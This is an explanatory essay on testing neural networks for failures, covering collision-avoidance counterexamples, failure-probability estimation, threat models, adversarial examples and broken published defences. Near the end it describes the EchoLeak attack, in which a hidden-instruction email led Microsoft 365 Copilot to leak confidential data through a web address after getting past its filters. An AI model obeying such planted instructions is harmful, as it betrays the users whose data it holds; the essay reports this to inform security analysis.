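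Random testing would probably have missed that case. Bak and Tran also simulated 150 million random encounters at constant, equal altitude, in 100 batches of 1.5 million, and found about 17 near collisions per batch. The slowest intruder in any of them flew at 632 mph. (One sentence in the paper says that the intruder was usually the slow aircraft, but the figures show the opposite.)

### What the closed-loop result adds

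A closed-loop counterexample is much stronger evidence of danger than a violation of property 2 or 8, because it follows the encounter to a near collision, so no later advisory can correct the mistake. Bak and Tran assumed that the sensors are perfect, that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, and that the unmanned aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately. A failure under these conditions therefore comes from the system itself, though noise and delay might add to the problem.

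The same favourable assumptions weaken a proof of safety, because a real intruder may turn and real sensors make errors. Bak and Tran proved safety in one restricted case, in which the unmanned aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 mph). The proof, which took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cells, applies only to the version that rounds its measurements, so the original networks might still fail at those speeds. It also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,400 feet per second could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks, because they cross it in less than half a second.

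Just below that speed range, Bak and Tran found a counterexample with the unmanned aircraft at 964 feet per second. It is less convincing than the others, partly because the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when they reach the same altitude, only 1.5 feet inside the limit. The two papers also differ on when the system changes networks. Among the nine times to equal altitude, Katz and colleagues list 40 seconds where Bak and Tran list 50, and the recorded run changes networks as if 50 were correct. If 40 is correct, the run used the wrong network for part of the encounter, and such a narrow failure might disappear. The part of the proof that covers aircraft at different altitudes also depends on which value is correct. The other three counterexamples don't, because the aircraft stay at the same altitude throughout.

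The counterexamples don't show how often such encounters would happen. Bak and Tran found 17 near collisions in 1.5 million runs, or about one in 88,000, but they drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole operating range, so an intruder near the speed of sound was as likely as one at 200 mph. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, had already tested a network version of the table in 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. Bak and Tran say that these encounters were based on how aircraft actually manoeuvre, and put the probability of a near collision in such tests at about one in 10,000. The network had fewer near collisions, alerts and reversals of advice than the table did.

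These results are compatible because a system can prevent many more near collisions than it causes and still steer some aircraft into danger they would otherwise have avoided. We can't identify the near collisions the system caused by comparing only the totals with and without it, or tell from Bak and Tran's counterexamples alone whether aircraft would be safer without it.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to aircraft in service. Bak and Tran call the system an early prototype in their title, and Katz and colleagues describe the networks as a possible replacement for the table. ACAS Xu has developed further since then, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a performance standard for it from RTCA, an American organisation that develops aviation standards. But the standard doesn't show that any approved aircraft uses these 45 networks. The counterexamples also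 don't show that the original table is unsafe, because Bak and Tran didn't test it in the same encounters.

### Any failure, the most likely failure, or the probability of failure

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks in testing such a system. Here x is everything the environment does during one run, such as the intruder's turns and the sensor errors in each second, and p(x) is how likely x is.

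- Falsification looks for any x that causes a violation.
- Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the x with the highest p(x) among those that cause a violation.
- Failure probability estimation calculates the violation rate, which here is the total probability of all such x.

Bak and Tran's search is falsification. A small example shows how much the three answers can differ. An intruder flies for ten seconds. Each second, it turns toward the unmanned aircraft with probability 0.1 and otherwise holds its course. The aircraft collide if the intruder turns in at least four of the ten seconds.

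| Task | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Find any failure | For example, the intruder turns in all ten seconds | 1 in 10 billion |
| Find the most likely failure | For example, it turns in the first four seconds only | 1 in 19,000 |
| Estimate the probability of failure | 848 different sequences lead to a collision | 1 in 78 |

Someone who saw only the ten-turn sequence might dismiss a collision as too unlikely to matter. The most likely failure gives a better idea of what a collision would look like, but the total probability of a collision is about 240 times the probability of that one failure, because there are so many other ways to collide.

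Corso and colleagues describe a simple way to search for the most likely failure. While a run is safe, the search tries to make it less safe, for example by reducing the smallest distance between the aircraft. After finding a collision, it looks for more likely ones. In the example, it could start with ten turns and replace them one at a time with seconds of straight flight. Each replacement makes the sequence nine times more likely. The replacements end at four turns, because removing another would prevent the collision. The search might return any of the 210 sequences with exactly four turns, which are all equally likely.

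Estimating the total probability of failure is harder when failures are rare. Multi-level splitting approaches failures in stages, while importance sampling makes them more common in simulation and then corrects for the change. In the example, a tester could simulate an intruder that turns with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1. About 62% of runs would then end in a collision, and the tester would weight each collision by the ratio of its real probability to its probability in the simulation. A collision with exactly four turns would count as about 0.044 of a collision. The weighted average is still 1 in 78, but estimating it takes far fewer runs.

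One set of tests can serve all three tasks. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator, and fitted a statistical model that predicts the conditions in which the network will miss the runway. They used this model to choose further tests where its predictions were uncertain, at the edges of the failure regions, and in conditions where failures are likely to occur in use. The tests produce a list of failures, the most likely failure, and an estimate of the total probability of failure. According to the team, the method was being used to supplement the American aviation regulator's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

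Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, estimated the probability of collision for a different avoidance system, which advises pilots to climb or descend. They trained a network to vary the intruder's vertical speed according to where the two aircraft were, so that more simulated encounters ended in collision. For reference, they ran 10 million ordinary random simulations, which gave a collision probability of about one in 45,000.

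Each estimate then used only 50,000 simulations. Ordinary random sampling would produce about one collision in that many runs, and its estimates were off by 54% on average, compared with 18% for the new method.

An estimate can also be badly wrong if the search finds only some of the ways to fail. Delecki and colleagues tested an older form of importance sampling on a simulated pendulum that can fall to either side. It sampled falls to only one side, and its estimate was 54% too low. The avoidance system's estimate of one in 45,000 also depends on how the team modelled the intruder. That figure is a probability per encounter, so calculating collisions per flight hour would require knowing how often aircraft have such encounters.

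## Would an attacker be able and willing to use it?

The estimate of one collision in 45,000 encounters assumes that the intruder's pilot isn't trying to hit anyone. A pilot who wanted a collision would fly the rare sequence of climbs and descents on purpose, so its low natural probability would be no protection. The same is true of any failure that someone can trigger on purpose. But an attacker still has to find the right input and get it into the system, and the result has to be worth the effort.

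Many counterexamples are no use to an attacker. To use the slightly altered picture of a stop sign, for example, someone would have to get inside the car's computer, and anyone with that much access could probably interfere with the brakes directly.

### What a threat model has to state

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sets out what researchers should specify before calling an error a security problem.

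Which errors are useful to an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. Someone banned from a building wants its face-recognition camera to misidentify them as anybody else. This is an untargeted attack, because any wrong answer will do. A thief with a stolen phone needs a targeted attack, in which the phone misidentifies the thief as its owner.

The threat model also has to state what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's internal numbers and its training data. In a black-box attack, they can only submit inputs and see the answers, and the system's owner may limit the number of inputs.

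The outcome also depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If spammers settle on a trick, such as misspelling the words that filters look for, the filter's designers can collect examples and train the filter to recognise them. If the designers have to finish the filter first and then leave it alone, the spammers can study it and choose a trick that works. Research on defences has mostly assumed the second case, which is harder for the defender because a finished network must withstand every attack that anyone might invent later.

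Finally, the threat model has to state which inputs the attacker may submit. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five cases.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with a change that nobody can notice | None that the team found convincing |
| A given input, with any change that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast that has to stay watchable |
| Any input that looks ordinary to a person | A disguise that has to get past guards as well as a camera |
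| Any input that carries a required content | Spam that has to contain the advertisement, or malware that has to run |
| Any input at all | Whatever will unlock a stolen phone's face scanner |

Their pay-per-view example shows why attackers seldom need a small change. A pirate streams a boxing match to people who haven't paid, while a program looks for streams that match the original broadcast. The pirate has to preserve the fight but doesn't have to hide the changes, because the viewers want the stream to stay up and will tolerate a cropped picture or a wide border. Real pirates do this, and some simply film a television screen. These changes are far outside any norm ball that a verifier would check, so a proof that the program tolerates changes of 2/255 wouldn't stop the pirate.

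### The charge against the norm ball

Gilmer and colleagues reviewed well over fifty papers on defences. Nearly all of them gave the attacker a randomly chosen input and allowed any change smaller than ε. Many described such changes as a security threat, but few discussed a real system that someone would attack this way. The team looked for a product where the attacker would need an unnoticeable change, but found no convincing example.

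An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign, the papers' most common example, can put a bag over it or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. A driver who wants to avoid traffic-camera fines can buy a clear spray intended to overexpose photographs of the number plate. If the driver instead altered the plate so that software misread it, a person would probably review the photograph. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a subtle change may go unnoticed for longer and is easier to deny, but they argue that attackers can usually do without it.

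The papers' rules also permit an attack that takes no skill. The attacker submits unmodified, ordinary inputs until the network gets one wrong. This takes 20 attempts on average if the network gets 5% of ordinary inputs wrong, and ten if robust training raises that error rate to 10%. Many of the reviewed defences did raise the ordinary error rate, which made this attack easier.

The team then tested a digit classifier that nobody had broken under its own rules, which allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Changing only the background, by any amount, defeated the classifier on every image. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well, and it took a median of six attempts and no knowledge of the network.

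This is a stronger argument against relying on proofs than against taking counterexamples seriously. An attacker who is free to make any change that keeps the content can also make a tiny one, so they can still use a counterexample in the norm ball if they can deliver the exact pixel values. The pirate, who uploads a video file, might be able to. A proof for the norm ball doesn't cover the larger changes that the same attacker could make.

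### What spammers and phishers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence from working systems. Attacks such as projected gradient descent compute gradients to find errors.

Their first case study describes how Facebook blocks spam. Facebook checks whether a program is operating the account, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether it behaves unusually, for example by posting too fast. A classifier examines the post itself only after these checks. Research papers typically attack a classifier on its own. On Facebook, an attacker who submits thousands of slightly different images to find one the classifier misses is likely to trip an earlier check, and usually can't tell which check stopped them.

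The paper's description is first-hand, since one author worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, but it includes no figures for how much spam gets past each check. The earlier checks also do little to stop a real user who posts something forbidden once, by hand, from their own account. The classifier may then be the only defence.

For the second case study, the team examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and was unsure about 9,174 that imitated the 40 most popular targets. Two team members reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The tricks were simple, and none required computing a gradient. On 25 pages the phishers had changed the style of the company's name, on 23 they had blurred the logo, and on 20 they had cropped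 it or other parts of the page. They had also misspelled words such as "password" on some pages.

However, the team looked only at pages that the detector couldn't classify confidently. A page that fully evaded the detector would have been confidently labeled safe and never reached an analyst, which is the result a gradient-based attack is designed to produce. The study is therefore good evidence that phishers use simple tricks, but it only weakly supports the claim that they use nothing else. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out gradient methods even for the 100 pages, since the finished page doesn't show how its author made it.

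The third case study is a competition held in 2021. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the pages' code so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams got every page past every detector. The organisers ranked these teams by how many queries they had sent to the detectors.

| Place | Queries | Time until the last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 42 days, two people |
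| 2nd | 343 | Not given |
| 3rd | 608 | 12 days, one person |
| 4th | 9,982 | Not given |

The winners' attack used the fewest queries. The third-placed contestant took much less time, although the winners spent part of their 42 days waiting to see what others achieved. The fourth team probably automated its search, so its many queries may have taken little human effort. A real attacker would choose whichever method best suited their own limits on queries, time and effort.

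The contestants could see each detector's score for every page they submitted, which the phishers in the second case study couldn't. This probably made the task easier than a real attack. Still, the contest shows that people with enough time and motivation can defeat several detectors at once. Criminals may mostly use simple tricks only because those still work.

### How many attackers can reach the network?

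*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked 271 people who work with AI in industry how much access outsiders have to their systems. Only 4.1% said outsiders can both obtain the model and submit inputs, which is the access a white-box attack needs. For a black-box attack, which doesn't need the model, the figure was 34.6%.

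They also asked how many queries an outsider may make, and compared the answers with the number that 11 published black-box attacks need.

| Number of queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | About 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
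| Unlimited | About 16% | 0 |

The other 19% didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues see a mismatch because most of the attacks need 100 to 1,000 queries and few companies set their limit in that range. But a system that allows more than 1,000 queries is also open to those attacks. About 24% of the practitioners work on such a system (the sum of the last three rows).

The survey measured access, which doesn't show that anyone has attacked a system. The sample was mostly from Europe and North America, and 70 people skipped some questions. Participants could report only the access they knew about, so the paper warns that real exposure may be higher. For instance, a limit of 100 queries per account may not stop someone who can open 50 accounts.

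Some published attacks need access that the supposed attacker would rarely have. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines an attack on software that flags hospital staff who open patients' records without good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who opens a series of other records to make the improper access look normal. To choose those records, the attacker needs to know how the detection model works and what is in the access log, which has about 82,500 entries a week.

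When the attacker had the full log, the improper access escaped detection 77% of the time and the covering accesses always did. With 30% of the log, the rates were 70% and 25%. Even 30% is nearly 25,000 entries, and Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 entries a week. That estimate may be low, since one patient's visit can produce several entries, but the true number would have to be more than 170 times the estimate for the doctor to know 30% of the log. Someone in the hospital's IT department might be able to see that much of the log, but they could bypass the detector altogether.

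### When is a robust network worth its cost?

Robust training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary inputs, so a company may lose more from extra mistakes than it saves by stopping attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) gives a simple model of this choice. In it, A is the accuracy of an ordinary network, z is the accuracy lost through robust training, and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ.

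Assume that every attack on the ordinary network succeeds, and that attacks on the robust network succeed only as often as it makes ordinary mistakes. The average cost per input is then

ordinary network: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust network: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z).

Subtracting one from the other shows that the robust network is cheaper when

cₐp(A − z) > cₙ(1 − p)z.

The left side is what it saves on attacks, and the right side is what its extra mistakes cost on ordinary inputs. If the two kinds of error cost the same, the condition simplifies to

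z < A × p.

If a network is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, A × p is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust network must be more than 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

The two costs can be very different, however. If a bank's software approves a loan by mistake, the borrower may return the money or a court may recover it. A fraudster may already have moved it abroad. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary mistake, the condition becomes

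z < rAp / (1 − p + rp).

| Cost of an attack, relative to an ordinary mistake | Largest acceptable accuracy loss, 1% attacks | Largest acceptable accuracy loss, 0.01% attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.95 points | 0.0095 points |
| 10 times | 8.7 points | 0.095 points |
| 100 times | 48 points | 0.94 points |

If attacks are costly, a robust network can be worth having even if it is much less accurate. At 48 points, though, it would be right less than half the time, so the bank should ask whether it needs a network for this job.

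Robust training also costs money. In the formula that includes this cost, Raff and colleagues subtract the losses from attacks on the robust network where they should add them. With the sign corrected, and equal error costs c, the robust network pays for itself when

c(Ap − z) > D,

where D is the additional training cost per input. This agrees with the paper's own final result, so the slip seems to affect only the intermediate formula. The paper also says that a robust network helps most when the ordinary one is least accurate, but the formula implies the opposite, because Ap grows with A.

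Suppose ordinary training costs $10,000 and robust training costs 100 times as much, the low end of the paper's range. Each error costs $10, and robust training reduces accuracy by half a point. If A is 95% and p is 1%, the company saves 4.5 cents per input and recovers the additional $990,000 after 22 million inputs. If robust training reduced accuracy by a full point, the company would never recover the money.

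The results depend on how often attacks succeed. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. If attacks succeed at that rate against the ordinary network, the largest acceptable loss in the equal-cost example falls from 0.95 points to 0.28. If all attacks succeed against the ordinary network and half still succeed against the robust one, the limit is about 0.5 points.

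Companies may also have cheaper defences, such as requiring a credit card before accepting inputs or retraining the network every few months so that old attacks stop working. In one of the paper's cases, criminals in China used stolen photographs and faked video to get past a government face-recognition system, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. The paper suggests issuing identity keys in person, which would have done more to prevent the fraud than a better face classifier. It recommends robust networks mainly for governments, banks and companies whose models many other businesses use, and for cases where attackers can get hold of the model.

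### One working input can be enough

The break-even rule treats p, the share of inputs that are attacks, as fixed, but people send more attacks when attacks work. If a company sees one attack in 10,000 inputs, it should accept almost no loss of accuracy under the equal-cost rule. If someone then publishes an input that works and attacks rise to 5%, the acceptable loss rises to 4.75 points, but the company needs time to train a new network. Raff and colleagues recommend estimating p by checking a random sample of predictions, but this only measures past attacks.

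Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of Gilmer's paper, explains in a separate passage of it why the rarity of errors doesn't protect a network. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel up or down by ε, whichever direction increases the network's error. This produces one particular image for a given photograph. If pixel values are continuous, the probability of drawing that image at random is zero, yet most undefended networks very probably get it wrong. The attacker can therefore expect to succeed on the first attempt, and again with the next photograph. Goodfellow argues that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, and that the total share of inputs that cause errors is usually irrelevant.

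An attacker who can reuse an attack pays to find it only once. Suppose a spammer spends $5,000 to find a phrase that gets messages past a filter, and each message then earns one cent on average after costs. The spammer breaks even after 500,000 messages. If the filter's owner notices and blocks the phrase after 100,000 messages, the spammer loses $4,000. A quick response can make an attack unprofitable even if the network is easy to fool, but it does much less against someone who needs to succeed only once.

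Raff and colleagues describe a reusable attack on Cylance, an antivirus product that used machine learning. Researchers took the product apart and found text that it associated with trusted programs. When they added this text to malicious files, Cylance classified the files as harmless. Anyone could buy the product and study it, and the same text worked on many files. Raff and colleagues conclude that a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies in this case. The researchers reported the flaw to the company, and the paper doesn't record any criminal use of it.

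An attacker may not need to search on the target. Networks trained for the same task often make similar mistakes, so an attacker can look for a counterexample on a substitute and try it on the real system. In another of the paper's cases, researchers noticed that the spam filter Proofpoint left information about its decisions in the emails it processed. They used this information to train a copy, found messages that fooled the copy, and sent those to the real filter. Proofpoint had other defences that the attack didn't touch, so getting past this component didn't mean the whole product had failed.

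Transfer is unreliable. In the tests of commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations failed every time. But an attacker who can try several inputs needs only one to work. If each input has an independent 33% chance of working, five attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success.

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how an attacker could cause harm with a single crafted input. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In June 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, described an attack called EchoLeak that began with one email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. When they later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email along with confidential documents, follow the instructions, and put confidential text in a web address. The employee's browser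 would then load that address automatically, sending the text to the attacker.

The email had to get past a filter for hidden instructions and several restrictions on outside links, and Aim Labs found a way around each of them. It didn't have to resemble any particular genuine email, so no norm ball constrained it. The specification it violated is roughly "no message from outside makes the assistant send out internal data". A counterexample to that specification is much closer to harm than a changed label on a photograph, because the violation is itself the data leak. An attacker needed only the employee's email address.

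Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it before Aim Labs published the details. It said no customers had been affected, and nobody has publicly confirmed that criminals used the attack. Victims would have been unlikely to report an attack, because the employee using Copilot would have seen little more than an ordinary answer.

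## How have robustness researchers read single adversarial examples?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the first adversarial examples for deep image networks while studying how networks learn, not how to attack them (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). For each image, they picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give that label. They succeeded with every image they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich", although people could hardly see the changes.

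Random changes caused far fewer errors than designed ones. On one small digit classifier, designed changes with a typical size of 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, caused an error on every training image, while random noise with a typical size of 0.1 caused none. When the noise had a typical size of 1, which leaves digits that people can barely read, a network still got 51% of them right.

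Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples have an "extremely low probability" yet lie close to virtually every test image, much as rational numbers (fractions) lie close to every number. They added that they didn't know how often such inputs appear.

### How a puzzle became a security claim

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the comparison with a classifier that sorts real numbers into positive and negative but gets every fraction wrong. A real number drawn at random is almost certainly not a fraction, so the classifier passes any random test. But every number has fractions as close to it as you like. The paper asks why a trained network would ever learn such a strange rule.

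The comparison can't be exact either. A network's scores normally change continuously with its input, so if a wrong class scores highest at one point, it also scores highest in a small region around that point. The errors therefore fill some volume, and if inputs can fall there, the probability of an error may be tiny but isn't zero.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler cause, the almost linear behaviour of networks. Suppose a score adds up 3,072 colour values, each with a weight of +1 or −1. If someone changes every value by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 3,072ε. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only about 55ε (√3,072 × ε). An error can therefore be close to every image and still be very hard to hit at random, even without strange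 pockets of error.

Neither explanation involves an attacker. The security argument grew as researchers moved from image files to physical objects. Some printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with phones and found that networks still misclassified them. In February 2017, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* recommended the subject as "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could address in the short term. In July, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) opened with the fear that a subtly altered stop sign "could lead to fatal car accidents", then argued against it.

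### The 2017 dispute over moving cameras

Lu's team, at the University of Illinois, thought a pattern that fools a camera at one distance would fail at others, so a car driving toward a sign would read most frames correctly. They used three methods to alter 100 photographs of stop signs to fool the YOLO detector. Two of the methods could change each colour value by up to 51 steps out of 255, far more than in most research. The team printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances.

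| Printed sign | Detected from 0.5 m | Detected from 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| The same method in 20 smaller steps | 29% | 27% |
| The 2013 search method | 34% | 33% |

At 0.5 m, the best attack cut detection by more than half. At 1.5 m, none of the attacks made a clear difference, but the detector also missed nearly three-quarters of the unaltered signs. In one case, however, signs that the team had designed on a separate classifier had a larger effect from farther away. They cut detection at 1.5 m to 7%, compared with 30% for unaltered signs.

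The A4 prints stood in for larger signs seen from farther away. Even for a 30-inch stop sign, the largest the paper lists, viewing a print from 1.5 m is equivalent to viewing the real sign from only about 5 m. A car at 30 mph has to start braking 15 m from the line, so this test left out the distances that matter most.

The team also attached larger printed signs to a real stop sign and drove toward it several times with a camera on the windscreen, recording two frames a second. In two frames from one approach, the detector misclassified an altered sign as a sports ball. Otherwise, it detected altered signs about as well as unaltered ones. The detector wasn't controlling the car, and the paper doesn't give the number of approaches.

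The main weakness is that the team hadn't designed any of the patterns to survive movement. They concede that their attack on the detector wasn't ideal, because much of it targeted parts of the output unrelated to stop signs. Their conclusion that "we might not need to worry about it in many real circumstances" is milder than their title. They left open whether someone could build an example that works under most viewing conditions.

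OpenAI responded five days later, according to the news site Quartz. Its post *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) showed a printed picture of a kitten that a classifier mistook for a monitor or a desktop computer from many angles and distances. OpenAI agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile, and that enlarging one by as little as 0.2% could stop it from fooling the classifier. But it presented the kitten as a challenge to the claim that self-driving cars would be hard to trick.

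Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, describe the method, which they call Expectation Over Transformation.

1. Choose a wrong label and a range of conditions, such as rotations, distances, lighting and camera noise.

2. Create a batch of random versions of the object under those conditions.

3. Adjust the object's colours to make the wrong label more likely on average across the batch, with a penalty for visible changes.

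4. Repeat with new random versions.

In symbols, the method looks for the altered object x′ that maximises

E[log P(y | t(x′)) − λ d(t(x′), t(x))],

where y is the wrong label, t is a random change of viewing conditions, d measures how different the altered and original objects look, λ sets how much that difference counts, and E is the average over t.

The team tested the method on 1,000 images, using Inception-v3 as the classifier. Across 1,000 random transformations of each image, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time on average. The team also 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and correctly in two. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 and correctly in ten.

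One such turtle refutes the claim that changes of viewpoint always break an adversarial example. The paper also says it demonstrates conclusively that "adversarial examples are a practical concern in real-world systems". That doesn't follow from its experiments, which used no vehicle, no detector and no deployed product. The printed objects were designed with simulated camera distances that varied only from 2.5 to 3 units, a factor of 1.2, while a car that approaches a sign from 45 m to 4 m changes its distance by a factor of 11. The paper notes that the method guarantees nothing outside the chosen range. The 82% is a high failure rate, but it covers only views of one deliberately made turtle.

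Publicity extrapolated further from the result. In *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) asks readers to imagine a terrorist altering a bomb so that airport scanners miss it, but acknowledges that this is years away.

The Illinois group replied in October 2017 with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They tested stop signs from the RP2 attack, whose designers had cropped each picture to the sign before giving it to a classifier. A detector has to find the sign first, and the signs fooled neither YOLO nor Faster R-CNN. The group wrote that there was "currently no evidence" that any pattern could fool a detector under realistic changes of view.

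In December 2017, three of the July paper's four authors, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, defeated both detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, including with physical objects, though they needed large changes. *ShapeShifter* (2018) fooled Faster R-CNN with physical stop signs whose altered patterns people would notice, though they would still recognise the signs. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) confirmed that RP2's original patterns weren't enough to fool detectors and redesigned them, both to hide real signs and to make a detector report signs that weren't there.

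Lu's team was right that the attacks of mid-2017 didn't carry over to detectors, but wrong to suggest that this was a reason not to worry, because attackers can improve their methods. Athalye's team was right about what an improved method could do to a classifier. Neither team measured whether a car would stop at a stop sign. Later simulations showed that a car can stop in every run even when its detector misses the sign in most frames.

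### Three claims about 1,000 test images

Part of the confusion comes from assuming that one failure affects every claim about robustness equally. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, and a search has found counterexamples near 300 of those. The other 600 give it a robust accuracy of 60%. For one of the 600, image 417, the designers also have a certificate, which is a proof that the image's norm ball contains no counterexample. Then somebody finds and confirms a counterexample in that ball.

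| Claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No input within ε of image 417 gets a wrong label | Certified | False |
| Robust accuracy | 600 of 1,000 (60.0%) | 599 of 1,000 (59.9%) |
| Error rate on ordinary images | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The counterexample refutes the certificate. Either the verifier has a bug or, as in the floating-point experiments, the proof covers an idealised network rather than the program that runs. The counterexample doesn't refute any certificates the verifier issued for other images, but nobody should rely on them until someone has found the cause.

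Robust accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the uncertainty of about three points either way that comes from sampling 1,000 test images. The error rate on ordinary images doesn't change, because the classifier still labels the original image 417 correctly. The new input came from a search, so it isn't a random sample of the inputs the classifier will receive.

How researchers chose the image can matter more than the counterexample. If they tried a new search on all 600 images and found a counterexample only for image 417, robust accuracy is 59.9%. If they picked ten of the 600 at random and the search found one for each, they can be 95% confident that at least 74% of the 600 have a counterexample, which puts robust accuracy at about 16% or less.

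One of Szegedy and colleagues' digit classifiers got only 1.54% of ordinary test images wrong, yet they could find a counterexample near every image they tried.

### What it took to overturn published defences

After 2013, researchers published many defences, which are changes to a network or its training meant to withstand adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of robustness against attackers who know the whole network, but no mathematical proof. The team left out two defences that had proofs.

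Seven of the nine defences relied on what the team calls obfuscated gradients. Searches such as projected gradient descent use the gradient to choose each step, so a defence that makes the gradient unusable stops the search without removing the counterexamples.

Thermometer encoding is an example. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to 0.66 leaves the row the same, so it doesn't show which way the search should move next. To get around this, the team used the real encoding to compute the network's answer and a smooth approximation of it to compute the direction of the next step. Other defences altered each image at random, so the team averaged over the random alterations, as Athalye and his co-authors had done for the turtle.

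The table compares the accuracy under attack that some of the designers had reported with the accuracy that remained after the new attacks. Both figures use the designers' own limits on the size of the change.

| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
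| Compressing or rebuilding the image | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which "purifies" the image | 46% | 9% |

The team defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially, with an attack that succeeded 45% of the time. The other two defences are both forms of adversarial training, and the study lists their accuracies as 47% and 15%. The team couldn't reduce the robustness claimed for either, but a better attack might.

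PixelDefend's designers reported 46% accuracy under attack, so they already accepted that attacks succeed on more than half of the images. One more counterexample would not have challenged that figure. To overturn it, Athalye and colleagues had to find a method that works across many images. They ran their attacks on the entire test set for digits and small photographs, and on 1,000 random images from ImageNet, with between 100 and 10,000 search steps. They point out that a defender must show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one way around the defence, meaning one method rather than one input.

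The study also describes signs that a search for adversarial examples has failed. In the original tests of thermometer encoding, for example, a direct search left the adversarially trained network's accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples made for a different network lowered it to 67%. An attacker who knows everything about a network can use those examples too, so a thorough direct search should have done at least as well.

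### Studying norm balls without an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues argued that hardly any real attacker has to stay inside a norm ball. If so, the years of work on norm balls need another justification, and Goodfellow (2018) offers one in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write the 2013 paper, calls the norm ball a "toy game" and says it isn't a current, applied security problem.

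Goodfellow argues that the game solves a measurement problem. Researchers would like to know how a classifier does on every possible image, but someone would have to label all those images. A norm ball lets them copy a test image's label to every image near it instead of labeling each one. Goodfellow says it is a common misconception that the changes must be invisible. He wants ε to be as large as possible without changing the true label, so that the test covers more images. The experiments with altered digits showed that it is easy to set ε too high.

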